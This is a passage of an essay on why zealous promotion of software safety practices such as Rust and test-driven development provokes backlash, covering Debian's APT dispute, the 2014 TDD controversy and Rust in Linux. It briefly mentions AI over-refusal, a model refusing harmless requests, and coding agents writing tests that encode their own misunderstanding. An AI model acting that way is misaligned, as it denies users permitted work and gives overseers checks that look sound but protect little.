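# When zealous advocacy for engineering safety practices provokes backlash among practitioners

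## Safety practices, their advocates and what counts as backlash

Since the early decades of programming, some programmers have urged others to write safer software. They have promoted languages that rule out certain errors, testing routines, tools that search code for faults, and rules for keeping attackers out. Other programmers adopted some of these practices, ignored others, and sometimes became hostile to the people promoting them. Understanding why would help anyone who wants AI developers to adopt comparable safeguards. The resentment may have come from how the advocates behaved, or from problems they could not have fixed by behaving differently.

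A dispute from late 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of backlash. It concerned APT, the program that installs and updates software on Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain. On 31 October, Julian Andres Klode (2025) told Debian's developers in *Hard Rust requirements from May onward* that APT would depend on the programming language Rust from May 2026 at the earliest. Some volunteers maintain versions of Debian, called ports, for old or unusual processors. Klode gave maintainers of ports without a working Rust compiler six months to get one "or sunset the port", and added that "retro computing devices" should not hold the project back.

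Joerg Jaspert, another Debian developer, granted that there might be really good reasons to use Rust in APT, perhaps even good enough to drop old ports, though he did not think one maintainer should decide that alone. But he wrote that the way Klode had worded the mail negated those reasons, and that it came across as "if you dont like it, sod off, you don't matter". Sean Whitton (2025) agreed and told Klode he could do better. Klode (2025) replied to Jaspert that the complaint was fair and that he had been paraphrasing a chat with another prominent developer.

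David Kalnischkies (2025), who had worked on APT for sixteen years, deliberately did not discuss the tone but still objected to the change. He could not remember the last memory bug in the archive-reading code that Klode wanted to replace, and that code mostly handled data that APT already trusts. He also doubted that a second language would help a complicated program that hardly anyone wanted to work on. Paul Tagliamonte (2025) called the change welcome news and thought the neglected ports were decaying anyway. The LWN.net article *APT Rust requirement raises questions* described another concern, that a single maintainer had the power to make changes affecting so many others. If Debian had refused Rust at that point, the refusal alone would not have shown which objection caused it.

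### What the practices ask of a programmer

Four practices come up again and again in disputes like this one: memory-safe languages, static analysis, test-driven development and secure coding. A single mistake is enough to introduce all of them. This program, in the language C, reads a name from the keyboard:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
    char name[8];
    scanf("%s", name);
}
```

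A C compiler will build it. The variable `name` has room for eight bytes, which means seven letters and the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. If someone types twelve letters, the program writes past the end of `name` into neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who picks the extra bytes carefully can sometimes make it run code of the attacker's choosing.

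By default, a memory-safe language prevents errors of this kind, along with related ones such as using memory that the program has already freed. Python, Go and C# all qualify, but they rely on a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory at moments the programmer does not fully control. Rust does not need one, so its advocates can offer it as a replacement for C in operating systems and other low-level code. Rust programs usually read a line of text into a string that grows to fit. If the programmer instead uses an eight-byte array and copies twelve letters into it, the program halts before writing outside the array. When the compiler can detect the mistake in advance, as when the source code writes to the ninth element of an eight-element array, the program does not compile.

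Programmers who adopt Rust must learn strict rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and they often have to rewrite or wrap code that already works. They mark operations the compiler can't check with the keyword `unsafe` and take over responsibility for memory safety there. In 2019 the Microsoft Security Response Center reported that roughly 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogued were memory-safety faults, and its post *Why Rust for safe systems programming* concluded that Rust would most likely have eliminated them. The post also listed reservations, including how to regulate unsafe code across a large company and how poorly Rust worked alongside C++.

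Static analysis is automatic inspection of source code for faults without running it. Programmers run a tool, read the warnings, and fix or dismiss each one. The mistake in the example is close to a real one. In 2014 a free tool called cppcheck warned developers about a `scanf` call without a length limit in the X server, the software that draws windows on many Unix-like systems. The fault had been there since 1991, and Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, point out that several tools could have found it even before cppcheck appeared in 2009. The main demand static analysis makes on developers is for their attention. A warning after which the developer takes no positive action is an effective false positive, even if the fault is real, and developers soon stop reading warnings from a tool that produces many of them.

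Programmers who use test-driven development (TDD, also called test-first) work in short cycles that may last only minutes. They write a small automated test that fails because the code does not exist yet, write just enough code to pass it, tidy up the code, and start again. This guards mainly against code that does not do what its author meant and against later changes that break working code. It would expose the overflow only if the programmer thought to test a long name. TDD is therefore the least direct of the four as a safety measure, but its promoters still treated it as a professional duty, and other programmers rebelled against them in 2014.

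Secure coding is a set of design, coding and review rules meant to keep exploitable flaws out of software. One rule forbids reading text without stating a maximum length, and replacing `%s` with `%7s` would fix the example. Other rules address faults that memory-safe languages don't prevent, such as pasting a website visitor's text into a database command, which lets the visitor issue commands too. These rules take time in training and review. Many companies bundle them into a formal process, such as Microsoft's well-known Security Development Lifecycle.

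The counterpart in AI is the alignment practice, a routine development step meant to make a model behave as intended. Developers may test a model for deception before release, pay people to try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or run a second system to monitor an AI agent as it works. Some of the drawbacks look similar to those of other engineering safety practices. Monitors raise false alarms, and refusal training can lead to over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

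### Adoption, token compliance and backlash

Here, a practitioner is someone who builds the systems in question, either a programmer or a machine-learning engineer. Adoption means regular use of a practice in real work, not just approval or compliance on paper. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard work on how new ideas spread, distinguishes rejection, a decision not to adopt something, from discontinuance, a decision to drop it after adopting it. The difference matters because someone who drops a tool after a year has seen its drawbacks first-hand.

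Token compliance is meeting the letter of a requirement without doing the work it was meant to bring about. Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, found an example while reconstructing how two manufacturing firms had introduced new information systems. One plant kept running its own production-control system and entered data into the division's new one only to satisfy the division, so a count of the new system's users would have included that plant. The new database gradually went out of date. When headquarters complained, about every six months, the staff wiped it and loaded a fresh snapshot.

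Zealous advocacy is promotion that allows no exceptions, treats the practice as a test of personal or professional worth, or continues through public pressure after someone refuses. A programmer who writes at flexibeast.space draws a similar line between "promotion" and "evangelism". A promoter suggests a language for one project and mentions the likely costs, while an evangelist wants every project rewritten in it. The writer thinks evangelism often puts people off the language, but this is one person's testimony, with no count of how many were put off. Klode's notice meets one part of the definition because it allowed the ports no exception. It was also an order from someone able to carry it out, and an order can annoy people even when it is polite.

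Backlash is resistance that the advocacy itself provokes, beyond what the practice's burdens and merits would produce. Identifying it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under milder advocacy, which nobody observes directly. Kalnischkies's objections are resistance, but nothing in them suggests backlash. Jaspert comes closer because he complained that the mail had spoiled a case he might have accepted, but he did not turn against Rust.

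Practitioners' responses can be observed in four ways, and one can change without the others. Use of a practice is visible in the code and in the logs of the tools that check it. People reject the practice when they decline it, switch it off or remove it. Rejection of the advocate is separate, because a team can despise the person who introduced a tool and still run it every day. Organised opposition means people acting together, through petitions, votes or campaigns, and it need not be a reaction to zeal. In *Introduction of safety and quality standards for private health care providers*, a case study from Bosnia and Herzegovina, clinics saw the standards as complex and unsuited to their needs, and that perception helped to mobilise discussion among peers against the certification programme.

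### Why prevention spreads slowly

To judge whether advocates are to blame for slow adoption, we need to estimate how slow it would have been without them. Adoption is usually very slow, according to Rogers. He reports that a sea captain showed in 1601 that lemon juice prevents scurvy, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795.

He explains differences in speed largely by five attributes of an innovation, all of them as the potential adopter perceives them:

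- Relative advantage is the degree to which it seems better than what it replaces.
- Compatibility is its fit with existing values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use.
- Trialability is how far people can try it on a limited basis.
- Observability is how visible its results are to others.

Complexity slows adoption and the other four speed it up, with relative advantage and compatibility mattering most. Safety practices differ considerably on these attributes. A programmer can try a static analysis tool and delete it the same day. Moving a large C program to Rust is much harder to try on a small scale, and it may also score badly on compatibility for someone with twenty years of C experience.

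All four practices are also largely preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid something unwanted later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributes the slow spread of such innovations partly to the delay in the reward. When prevention works, the reward is an event that does not happen. A programmer who limits the length of a name that users can enter cannot tell whether the limit prevented an attack or whether no attack would have occurred. This reduces both the relative advantage and the observability of the practice.

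This does not hold everywhere. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, expected the preventive side of solar power to put Finnish customers off. Among 284 respondents, it was the strongest positive influence on intention to sign up. But the respondents were answering a survey on an electricity company's website, and stating an intention did not commit them to anything. Unlike a bounds check, solar panels also have a visible benefit from the first day, because they produce electricity.

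The better evidence for software is the survey by Witschey and colleagues, who asked developers at 14 companies and on 5 mailing lists about security tools. Each additional point of agreement, on a five-point scale, with "I have seen what others do using security tools" was associated with 4.46 times the odds of using such tools. The figure for working on software where security is very important was only 1.49. This fits Rogers well, since watching a colleague makes a hidden benefit a little more visible. Causation may also partly run the other way, because people who use the tools probably work among others who do.

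### Five explanations for resentment

Practitioners can be slow to adopt a safety practice without being angry about it. Where there is anger, most of these disputes involve five competing explanations: the practice costs too much, the evidence for it is weak, it is compulsory, it threatens someone's skill or status, or the advocate's manner offends. These explanations are worth separating because they lead to different predictions.

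If extra work is the main cause of backlash, resentment should be worst among the people with the most old code to convert or the most false alarms to read, and it should fade once the tools improve, whoever is promoting them. One of the firms Markus studied provided a natural test of this. It had installed an accounting system that was often out of service and awkward to enter data into, and the accountants in the firm's divisions hated it. By March 1978 the firm had fixed most of the technical faults, but the accountants were still resisting about a year later.

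Weak evidence should produce a different sort of complaint, in which people ask for data and cite local fault records, as in Kalnischkies's mail. A good study or a successful trial on their own code should persuade a fair number of them, and practices with strong evidence should attract less resentment than practices with little.

If compulsion causes resentment, resentment should jump when a voluntary practice becomes mandatory and drop when the mandate ends, even if the practice itself does not change. Psychologists call the urge to reassert one's freedom under pressure reactance. Rogers describes a 1974 American law under which new cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The public reaction was so hostile that Congress reversed the law, but the belts stayed in the cars. This case does not isolate the effect of compulsion, though, because the interlock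 was also a daily nuisance. Orders do not always backfire. In the survey by Witschey and colleagues, having superiors who expected the use of security tools was the second-strongest predictor of using them, with an odds ratio of 4.37.

Where skill or status is at stake, the resisters should be experts in the old way or groups whose work becomes open to inspection, and newcomers should hardly mind. Markus explained the accounting case this way. The new system let head-office accountants directly see figures that the divisions had previously summarised as they saw fit, and no technical fix could give the divisions that control back. She also noticed that complaints about ease of use masked deeper grievances. Few people will say in a meeting that they are afraid of becoming less important, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

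Markus's evidence has limits, and she called two cases "little more than suggestive". The plant that had been giving its division outdated data began using the new system properly in 1979, when business picked up. Markus took this to mean that the system now gave the staff power. An equally natural explanation, again based on effort, is that they had become too busy to keep track of everything in their heads, so the system was finally worth the trouble.

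The remaining possible cause is the advocate's manner. If it is the main cause, a politer request for the same practice should meet less resistance, people who never heard the advocate should not be angry, and some complaints should come from people who accept the practice, as in Jaspert's case. Here too the causes are hard to separate. Rogers describes a health worker who spent two years urging the women of a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven of two hundred families. Many of the poorer women saw her as a "dirt inspector", but local custom also held that only the sick should drink boiled water, so a more tactful visitor might have failed as well.

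A case history gives the order of events and the words people used, but it usually involves several causes at once, and disputes prominent enough to be documented are not a representative sample. Records of deployed tools show what people did, over years and on a large scale. Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) used such records to trace how automation tools spread through open-source projects, and found that social exposure and observability made a significant difference. However, records reveal little about motive, and token compliance can look like adoption in them. Researchers can ask about motive in surveys and interviews, but the answers depend on memory and on which reasons people are willing to give, and a correlation between two answers does not establish which caused the other. Only an experiment can hold the practice fixed and vary just the wording of the request, but its participants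 are often students working for an hour or two on someone else's small program, with no old code to protect and no reputation at stake.

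## Test-driven development and the 2014 dispute over it

Test-driven development (TDD) began as Kent Beck's personal habit. Within about ten years, some of its promoters were calling it a condition of being a professional. In 2014 David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, announced that he had given it up after trying it repeatedly. His account helps separate the causes of resentment because he described both what the practice did to his code and how its promoters made him feel.

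### From habit to professional duty

In a conversation recorded in 2014 and roughly transcribed as *Is TDD dead?*, Kent Beck traced his habit of writing tests before code to a programming book he had read as a child. The book advised readers to type out the output they expected and then write a program that produced it. Beck remembered this years later, after he had written a testing tool for Smalltalk. Writing a test that was sure to fail struck him as an obviously bad idea, so he looked for an easy way to try it, and it suited him very well. He attributed this partly to temperament, because big problems made him anxious and he could nearly always think of a small test even when he had no idea how to write the program.

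TDD spread as part of Extreme Programming, a set of team practices that Beck promoted. Martin Fowler, who worked with Beck on an early Extreme Programming project, recalled that the team had to deliver code and tests together from the start but only gradually began writing the tests first.

Beck then set out the method in his book *Test-Driven Development: By Example*, and others advocated it more forcefully. In 2004 the developer Tim Bray wrote that programmers who knew about TDD and didn't use it should be waking up in a cold sweat, because they were "being less than professional". He told managers to ask their engineers whether they used it and, if not, to "make them start". The title of a 2007 blog post that quotes him, *I Can't, in Good Conscience, Ignore TDD for Much Longer*, suggests that the appeal to conscience persuaded at least one reader.

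Robert Martin, a consultant whom many programmers know as Uncle Bob, argued for years that test-driven development (TDD) was part of being a professional. He made the case in *Professionalism and Test-Driven Development* (2007), in the magazine *IEEE Software*, and defended it that year against James Coplien, a respected writer on software design. InfoQ, a trade publication, released the exchange as *Coplien and Martin Debate TDD, CDD and Professionalism* (2008). Martin's thesis was that it had become "infeasible" for developers to consider themselves professional without TDD. He gave three laws for the practice. A programmer writes no production code until a unit test, which checks one small piece of the program, has failed. The programmer writes only enough of the test to make it fail, and then only enough code to make it pass. The cycle lasts perhaps 30 seconds.

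Coplien had seen projects get stuck after a few rounds of work because their programmers had built upwards from small tested procedures without an overall structure. He gave the example of a savings account, which in its simplest version is a number to add to and subtract from. A real bank calculates the balance from a long record of transactions, and he doubted that small improvements would ever turn the first version into the second. According to InfoQ's transcript, most of the disagreement about design faded as they talked. Both wanted a little structure first and running code soon afterwards, but Coplien "absolutely" rejected the claim about professionalism.

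InfoQ (2008) reported a suggestion from Alistair Cockburn, another Agile author, that Martin could treat having good unit tests as the mark of a professional and argue separately that TDD was the better way to get them. Martin did not separate the two claims. In 2009 he declared that "The controversy is over", which the blog post *Programming Knowledge* (2009) quoted with some irritation. In *Flipping the Bit* (2012) he asked readers to believe that TDD saves time "in every case and every situation without exception amen". He was partly joking, since his examples included a starship seconds from exploding, but he did want programmers to refuse when a boss told them to skip the tests. His advocacy was zealous in both content and tone, although he had earlier admitted that he sometimes wrote code first himself.

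That admission came in *Echoes from the Stone Age* (2009), where he also wrote that anyone who thought TDD slowed programmers down was "living in the stone age". He illustrated the admission with a sorting program. Tests on lists of zero to four items led him step by step to bubble sort, a simple but slow method, and he knew of no series of tests that would lead to the much faster quicksort. Some of his readers were furious. One, signing as Angry Man, accused him of "clean code fanaticism" and mocked the idea that tests could produce an algorithm, yet used TDD every day. His anger looks more like backlash than a refusal to use TDD would, because he objected only to an inflated claim about the practice. The hostility went both ways. In a comment thread under *Test-Driven Development?* (2011), a programmer who said that TDD and Agile were making him think of leaving the profession was told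 that the world would be better if he did.

### One cycle on a small function

A function that works out someone's age is enough to show the method, and also why people argue about its effect on design. The programmer, working in Python, starts with a test:

```python
def test_on_birthday():
    assert age(date(1990, 6, 10), date(2014, 6, 10)) == 24
```

It fails because there is no `age` function yet. The programmer writes one:

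```python
def age(born, today):
    return today.year - born.year
```

The test passes. (Someone following Martin's third law to the letter would have returned the number 24 and waited for another test to force a calculation.) The next test tries the day before the birthday:

```python
def test_day_before_birthday():
    assert age(date(1990, 6, 10), date(2014, 6, 9)) == 23
```

The function returns 24, so this test fails, and the programmer corrects the function:

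```python
def age(born, today):
    years = today.year - born.year
    if (today.month, today.day) < (born.month, born.day):
        years = years - 1
    return years
```

Both tests now pass. The last step is refactoring, in which the programmer tidies the code without changing what it does, then reruns the tests to make sure they still pass. The programmer might then start another cycle to handle people born on 29 February.

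The function takes today's date as an input. A function that looked up the date itself would be more natural, but a test expecting 24 would start failing a year later. David Heinemeier Hansson used a similar function in his RailsConf 2014 keynote. In Ruby, the language he works in, a programmer can replace the clock during a test without changing the function. He said that promoters of TDD would call this dirty and insist on passing the date in.

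One extra function argument hardly matters, but the added complexity matters more when the code depends on a database. Databases are slow to use in tests, so programmers who want every test to finish almost instantly put an extra layer between the code and the database, which lets the test substitute a fake, called a mock. If they do this throughout a website, anyone reading the code has to follow each request through several more layers.

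### Hansson's essay

Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. His essay *TDD is dead. Long live testing* (23 April 2014) opens by comparing "test-first fundamentalism" to abstinence-only sex education.

Much of it concerns manner. TDD had first seemed to him "a courteous invitation", but over the years the rhetoric became louder, angrier and "more mean-spirited", until its promoters were using it to declare others unfit to write software. He felt bad about not complying. He would try test-first for a few weeks, feel proud, give it up and feel ashamed. In public he at best hinted that he didn't always do it, and at worst went on endorsing it as "the right way", which he regretted. In the keynote he likened TDD to a diet whose followers blame themselves when it fails and buy another book. There was money in the advice, at any rate. Martin's company provided the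 first Extreme Programming training courses, as Heusser noted in *Do Professional Programmers Need a Code of Conduct?*

David Heinemeier Hansson also objected to test-driven development on engineering grounds, regardless of how its advocates promoted it. He argued that writing unit tests first pushes programmers to add "intermediary objects and indirection" to avoid the database, files and the browser, and that it draws attention away from testing the whole system. He let his own tests use a real database, and wanted more tests that operate a website through its pages, as a visitor would.

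Hansson also credited TDD with teaching him to test. He allowed that test-first might have been needed as a battering ram against the industry's "sorry lack" of automated tests, in which case the overstatement did some good. He warned readers against a new religion of testing only whole systems, though his essay also used strong language, promising his community "serious deprogramming".

By his own account, the two sets of complaints explain different parts of his behaviour. He stopped writing tests first because, each time, "it started hurting my designs", so politer promoters would probably have lost him too. The shaming explains why he hid that he had stopped, and probably why he finally wrote a manifesto instead of quietly working his own way. It also made him keep trying again, so for some years the pressure may have increased his use of TDD. But because he hid his objections, the promoters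 heard an endorsement from someone who could have told them where the method failed.

### Martin's replies

Martin first replied on the blog of the software company 8th Light. He rejected the word fundamentalism but defended the stridency. "As an industry, we suck," he wrote, and anyone not using TDD or something equally effective "should feel bad". Because he allowed equally effective alternatives, he was requiring a result rather than a procedure. Programmers needed tests that ran in seconds or minutes and that they trusted enough to release the software on, so they could clean up code without fear. Martin told Hansson to go ahead if his tests could do that, but doubted they could, since tests that work through a site's pages are slow and, he guessed, reach only a little more than half the code.

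A week or so later, in *Professionalism and TDD (Reprise)* (2014), Martin said he would not call people who disagreed unprofessional, and named Coplien and Hansson among programmers he admired. He wrote that TDD was not yet a prerequisite of professionalism and that his 2007 article had never claimed it was, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Coplien in 2007. He still expected TDD to become a prerequisite, perhaps even a legal one, and compared it to hand-washing, which doctors resisted for decades after Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that it saved lives. Semmelweis had evidence of a six-fold fall in deaths on his ward, whereas Martin listed recent software disasters without showing that TDD would have prevented any of them. Martin conceded that he might be "dead wrong".

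On 9 May, in a public conversation with Beck and Fowler, Hansson agreed that a feature isn't finished until it has tests. In another post for 8th Light, Martin concluded from this that tests must be critically important, and that people do critical things first. This doesn't follow, because inspecting a car's brakes is also critical and mechanics do it after fitting them.

Martin made a better argument in *Is TDD Dead?* (June 2014), where he said that participants in the debate had treated testing as a personal choice. Suppose half a team writes fast tests of isolated units and the other half writes slow tests of the whole system. The slow tests hold up colleagues who want to run everything every few minutes, and the gaps in coverage leave those colleagues without the confidence they need to change code. A team therefore has a legitimate reason to want everyone to test the same way. But the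 argument works equally well for a team that agrees on Hansson's approach. Martin predicted that teams and then companies would sort themselves into factions, and bet that the TDD faction would win.

### What Beck, Fowler and Hansson agreed on

Beck first responded with a sarcastic note, *RIP TDD*, listing the problems he would now need another technique to solve. He then suggested talking in public. He, Fowler and Hansson held five recorded conversations between 9 May and 4 June, and Fowler's minutes, *Is TDD Dead?* (2014), cover all five.

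They agreed on more than the essay suggests. All three valued what Fowler calls self-testing code, which is code with automated tests that can reveal most mistakes, and all three thought TDD was a good way to produce it in some situations. None of them defended heavy use of mocks, and Beck said he rarely used them. At a recent programming event at Facebook, his employer, Beck could use TDD for about half of his project. The other half had to process millions of log entries in formats that nobody had clearly specified, so he couldn't write a test in advance.

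They still disagreed about what caused the bad designs. Beck said that blaming TDD was like driving to a bad place and blaming the car. Fowler blamed a desire to isolate code from its surroundings. Hansson replied that the desire came from TDD, which nudged people towards a monstrosity "one test at a time". Fowler also remarked that less experienced people usually do too little refactoring, and a writer on Microsoft's developer site later argued that most developers' poor results look just like TDD without refactoring. Even if this is right, it only partly clears TDD, because the difficulty of a step that most people skip is a drawback of the method.

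They also disagreed about how often TDD was suitable and how widely it had been adopted. Hansson found it suitable for a small percentage of his work, while Beck could use it whenever he managed to split off part of a problem. Hansson thought TDD had "conquered all" and that it was time to discuss its drawbacks, such as projects with four lines of test code for every line of working code. Fowler, however, kept hearing of places where it had not yet caught on.

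In the last conversation, the three men discussed how TDD had been promoted. Hansson was sceptical of the excuse that beginners only act on bombastic advice, which he thought showed a lack of confidence in what one is teaching. Fowler also disliked dogma, but said that promoters have to keep repeating the basics to newcomers. Beck ended by flatly rejecting Hansson's claim that TDD was dead, but said he was glad that Hansson had set fire to it.

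Hansson became much friendlier when he talked with Beck and Fowler, who promoted test-driven development courteously and admitted its limits, but he did not change how he worked. This fits the idea that he was angry about how the practice had been promoted and rejected it for engineering reasons. However, Beck and Fowler were also asking for less than Martin had, and one can't tell from the minutes whether their courtesy or their smaller claim calmed him.

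### How much one defector can prove

Hansson's account is good evidence that shaming can drive a capable programmer who has given the practice a fair try to concealment and then to public revolt. The comments from 2009 show that others were angry too. Even *why tdd isnt crap*, a defence of the method on Hillel Wayne's website, criticises Martin for mocking people who don't share his beliefs.

It is unclear how common such experiences were. Hansson was looking back over several years and writing to persuade. He also had a stake in the design question, since some of the layered designs he attacked were meant to insulate programs from Rails, which he created. He was famous enough to confess safely, but a junior programmer on a team committed to TDD may not have been. The uproar is little evidence either way. *Examining the 'TDD is Dead' Controversy*, published by InfoQ, reported reactions from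 "of course" to "that's so stupid", but nobody counted how many people had felt shamed. The pressure may also have varied among groups of programmers. In *Design Driven Tests* (2014), published two weeks after the essay, another programmer who worked with Rails admitted under the heading "My dirty secret" that he sometimes did write tests first.

Hansson was harder to dismiss than most people who gave up TDD. When Ian Sommerville, who writes software engineering textbooks, stopped using it after a few months, Martin replied in *Giving Up on TDD* (2016) that Sommerville had quit too soon and had the symptoms of a novice. Sommerville said TDD had worked well on one system but failed on another, which drew complicated structures on screen, because he couldn't say in advance what a good result would look like. Beck had met nearly the same obstacle in his log entries. Beginners do sometimes give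 up too early, but if promoters blame every failure on lack of practice, no user's report can count against the method.

Milder promotion did not guarantee adoption either. According to *Kent Beck's career*, an online summary of an account of his working life, Beck posted a sign-up sheet for a TDD class at Facebook and nobody signed, while classes in Argentine tango and Excel next door were full. If the summary is accurate, a lack of interest was enough to keep TDD from being adopted there.

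### The tests stayed and the order did not

Martin's bet was half right. *Checking In on the State of TDD* (2023), by Holterhoff, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, described TDD as an ideal that developers "rarely adhered to", though hardly anyone doubted that tests were useful. Drupal, a free system for running websites, required tests with every change to its core but did not require programmers to write them first. Holterhoff gave examples and opinions but no figures, so this picture is rough, but it matches earlier signs that writing tests first had never become general practice. In *97 Things Every Programmer Should Know*, published the year after Martin declared the controversy over, Gerard Meszaros still congratulated people who wrote tests first as "early adopters".

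The backlash can't fully explain why testing lasted and writing the tests first didn't, since Martin and his allies had promoted both with equal force. Hansson objected only to the order, but the order is also harder to check. A reviewer can see whether a change includes tests, and a server can run them automatically, but finished code rarely shows whether the tests came first. A team can therefore enforce a rule requiring tests, while a rule about order depends on each programmer's belief that it helps.

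### TDD with AI agents

TDD has recently gained new supporters among programmers who work with AI agents. In a mid-2025 interview, *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025), Beck explained why he still used TDD with AI tools. In April 2026, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, published *Cycles of disruption in the tech industry* (2026), a report on a public discussion with Beck and Fowler. He described TDD as "back in style" and more relevant than ever for working with AI.

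Coding agents can write a test in seconds and spare programmers the tedium, which might suggest that effort had been the obstacle to test-driven development. Agents also weaken one of Hansson's objections. He had said that he thinks by writing the code out, but a programmer who delegates the code no longer does that. The programmer has to tell the agent what to build, and a failing test is a precise way to do so.

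But TDD has also become more useful. People who write their own code know roughly what it does, whereas an agent can give them hundreds of lines they have never read. Beck also told Orosz's audience that a tool could fail at a task one week and manage it the next, which makes an independent check more valuable. Since TDD now takes less effort and is also more useful, we can't tell from a revival whether the effort or the limited usefulness had held it back. A revival does suggest that the old resentment isn't much of a barrier once the trade-off improves.

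The evidence for the revival is weak so far, because Beck and Fowler have favoured TDD for decades and Orosz's article contains no count of users. Stronger evidence would be that people who had rejected TDD because of the effort it takes were now using it. Researchers would also have to check who writes the tests, because an agent that misunderstands a request can write a test containing the misunderstanding and then code that passes it. The team would then have tests written before the code, as TDD requires, but little of the protection they are supposed to give.

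## Rust in the Linux kernel and the dispute over its advocates

Rust also has a reputation for zealous promotion, but the people blamed for it are mostly anonymous commenters, whereas the loudest promoters of test-driven development were well-known people who used their own names. Other programmers jokingly call the commenters the Rust Evangelism Strike Force, because they so often respond to news of a bug in a C program by saying that the program should be rewritten in Rust.

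Some programmers say this has put them off. In LWN's *Comments on "Rust-for-Linux developer Wedson Almeida Filho drops out"* (2024), one reader of the Linux news site complained of "a shorter and shorter fuse with the pro-Rust crowd" and said they had stopped giving that crowd the benefit of the doubt years ago. Rust's defenders often reply that people who complain about zealots can rarely point to one. Something similar happened here when the reader called another comment idiotic and someone else saw nothing idiotic in it. The reader disagreed, but added that "maybe it's a problem on my end". The irritation was still real, and a reputation can put people off even if few people have earned it, but we can't tell from complaints like this one how many zealots there are.

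### The actix-web affair

The zealots were easy to identify in the case of Actix-web, a toolkit for building websites in Rust. Its author, Nikolay Kim, worked at Microsoft, but Actix-web was not a Microsoft project. It ranked first in many speed tests, but it also contained a lot of unsafe code, whose safety the compiler can't check.

Unsafe code is normal in a library, and the library can still be safe to build on. But a mistake in that code can affect every program that uses the library, including programs that contain no `unsafe` code of their own. Steve Klabnik, a longtime member of the Rust project, thought this explained much of what followed. In *A sad day for Rust*, which he wrote from memory just after Kim quit, he says programmers were already anxious that some important library would get this wrong. Then they found that much of the unsafe code in actix-web wasn't needed, and Kim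 more or less told them it was fine.

People sent Kim patches, and he turned them down. Users of Reddit, which the Rust project doesn't run, said ugly things about him. Kim eventually accepted changes that greatly reduced the amount of unsafe code, but then the cycle repeated. In January 2020 Sergey Davidoff published a test of Rust web software in which he reported that one function in Kim's code could produce two modifiable references to the same data. Rust normally forbids this, because one part of a program could then free memory that another part is still using. Davidoff added that the maintainers had refused to investigate. The abuse on Reddit was worse this time, and Kim quit.

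Kim objected to the rudeness and to how few people offered help, but not to people finding faults. DevClass' *Rust framework dev says 'I'm done with Open Source'…has second thoughts* quotes him as saying that he had always used unsafe code deliberately, believing it was safe, and was "very happy that someone found real problem". But Slashdot's *Framework Developer 'Ragequits' Open Source Community* reported that he had turned down proposed changes because he felt he had a better or more creative solution. Pride in his own design probably explains some of the earlier refusals, before the abuse worsened.

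More than 120 users signed a letter of sympathy. Kim had threatened to delete the code but instead restored it and handed control to another developer, Yuki Okushi, as Rust Magazine later recounted. The new team reviewed the unsafe code, and Actix said when it announced version 3.0 that it had addressed every known concern.

The code did become safer, and some Rust programmers have defended the pressure on roughly those grounds, arguing that education had failed and that Kim was hiding unsafe behaviour behind functions marked as safe. But volunteers had been offering to fix the code from the first round. The abuse added nothing to their patches, and because of it the project lost the person who had made it fast. Rust also lost some goodwill. Klabnik agreed that the faults were dangerous, but expected people to say from then on that the Rust community "will harass you if you use unsafe wrong".

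### A trial in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and includes about 30 million lines of C. Each area has one or more maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and pass them to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say. In 2022 Torvalds merged basic support for Rust into version 6.1. Ojeda (2025), who leads the Rust for Linux project, later wrote in the patch *rust: conclude the Rust experiment* that the purpose was to find out whether the language was worth the tradeoffs "technically, procedurally and socially". If the experiment went badly, the developers would remove Rust. Maintainers could continue working only in C if they wanted to.

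At a 2024 summit, two Rust developers had just been saying that they were content for Rust to be a second-class citizen when Ted Ts'o, who maintains one of the main Linux filesystems, interrupted them. He told them "you're not gunna force all of us to learn rust", according to a transcript that a user called raggi posted on a programmers' forum. Ts'o said that if he changed something, he would repair all the C code that depended on it, but not the Rust code. He also compared the promotion of Rust to a religion.

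Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the presenters, resigned on 28 August. In *Retiring from the Rust for Linux project* (2024), he wrote that after almost four years he no longer had the energy to respond to "nontechnical nonsense". Two days later DeVault (2024), a well-known critic of Rust, took Almeida Filho's side in *Rust for Linux revisited*. He called the project "a burnout machine" and estimated that putting Rust into Linux was one part coding to ninety-nine parts politics. He suggested that the Rust developers write their own Linux-compatible kernel, where they would have no maintainers to persuade.

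Ts'o's position was softer than his tone. pbonzini (2024) pointed out in *Positive vibes* that by late September Ts'o was saying he was willing to learn Rust but needed documentation and tutorials on writing filesystem code in it. This suggests that much of his resistance was about effort, and that good teaching material might reduce it.

The same month, a Rust supporter annoyed a kernel maintainer who was interested in the language. He maintained the Wi-Fi code and had in mind using Rust to make some critical parsing code safer, but he had said that he couldn't adopt it for core parts because it didn't yet work on every processor that Linux supports. A commenter on LWN implied that concerns like this were an excuse for disliking Rust. The maintainer replied that he had no choice about supporting those processors, and asked, "Do you actually think that helps rust's cause?" He added that the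 commenter's attitude probably wasn't representative of Rust's advocates.

### Who repairs the Rust code

The biggest dispute began in January 2025. Most hardware can move data into and out of memory without involving the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The details vary from one type of computer to another, so the kernel has a shared layer of C code that hides the differences from drivers, the programs that operate particular devices. Christoph Hellwig was a maintainer of that layer. A driver that needs a block of memory to share with a device calls this function:

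```c
void *dma_alloc_coherent(struct device *dev, size_t size,
                         dma_addr_t *dma_handle, gfp_t gfp);
```

The function returns the processor's address for the block and stores the device's address for it in `dma_handle`. Abdiel Janulgue had written a Rust wrapper, a small module that calls the C functions and that every Rust driver could share.

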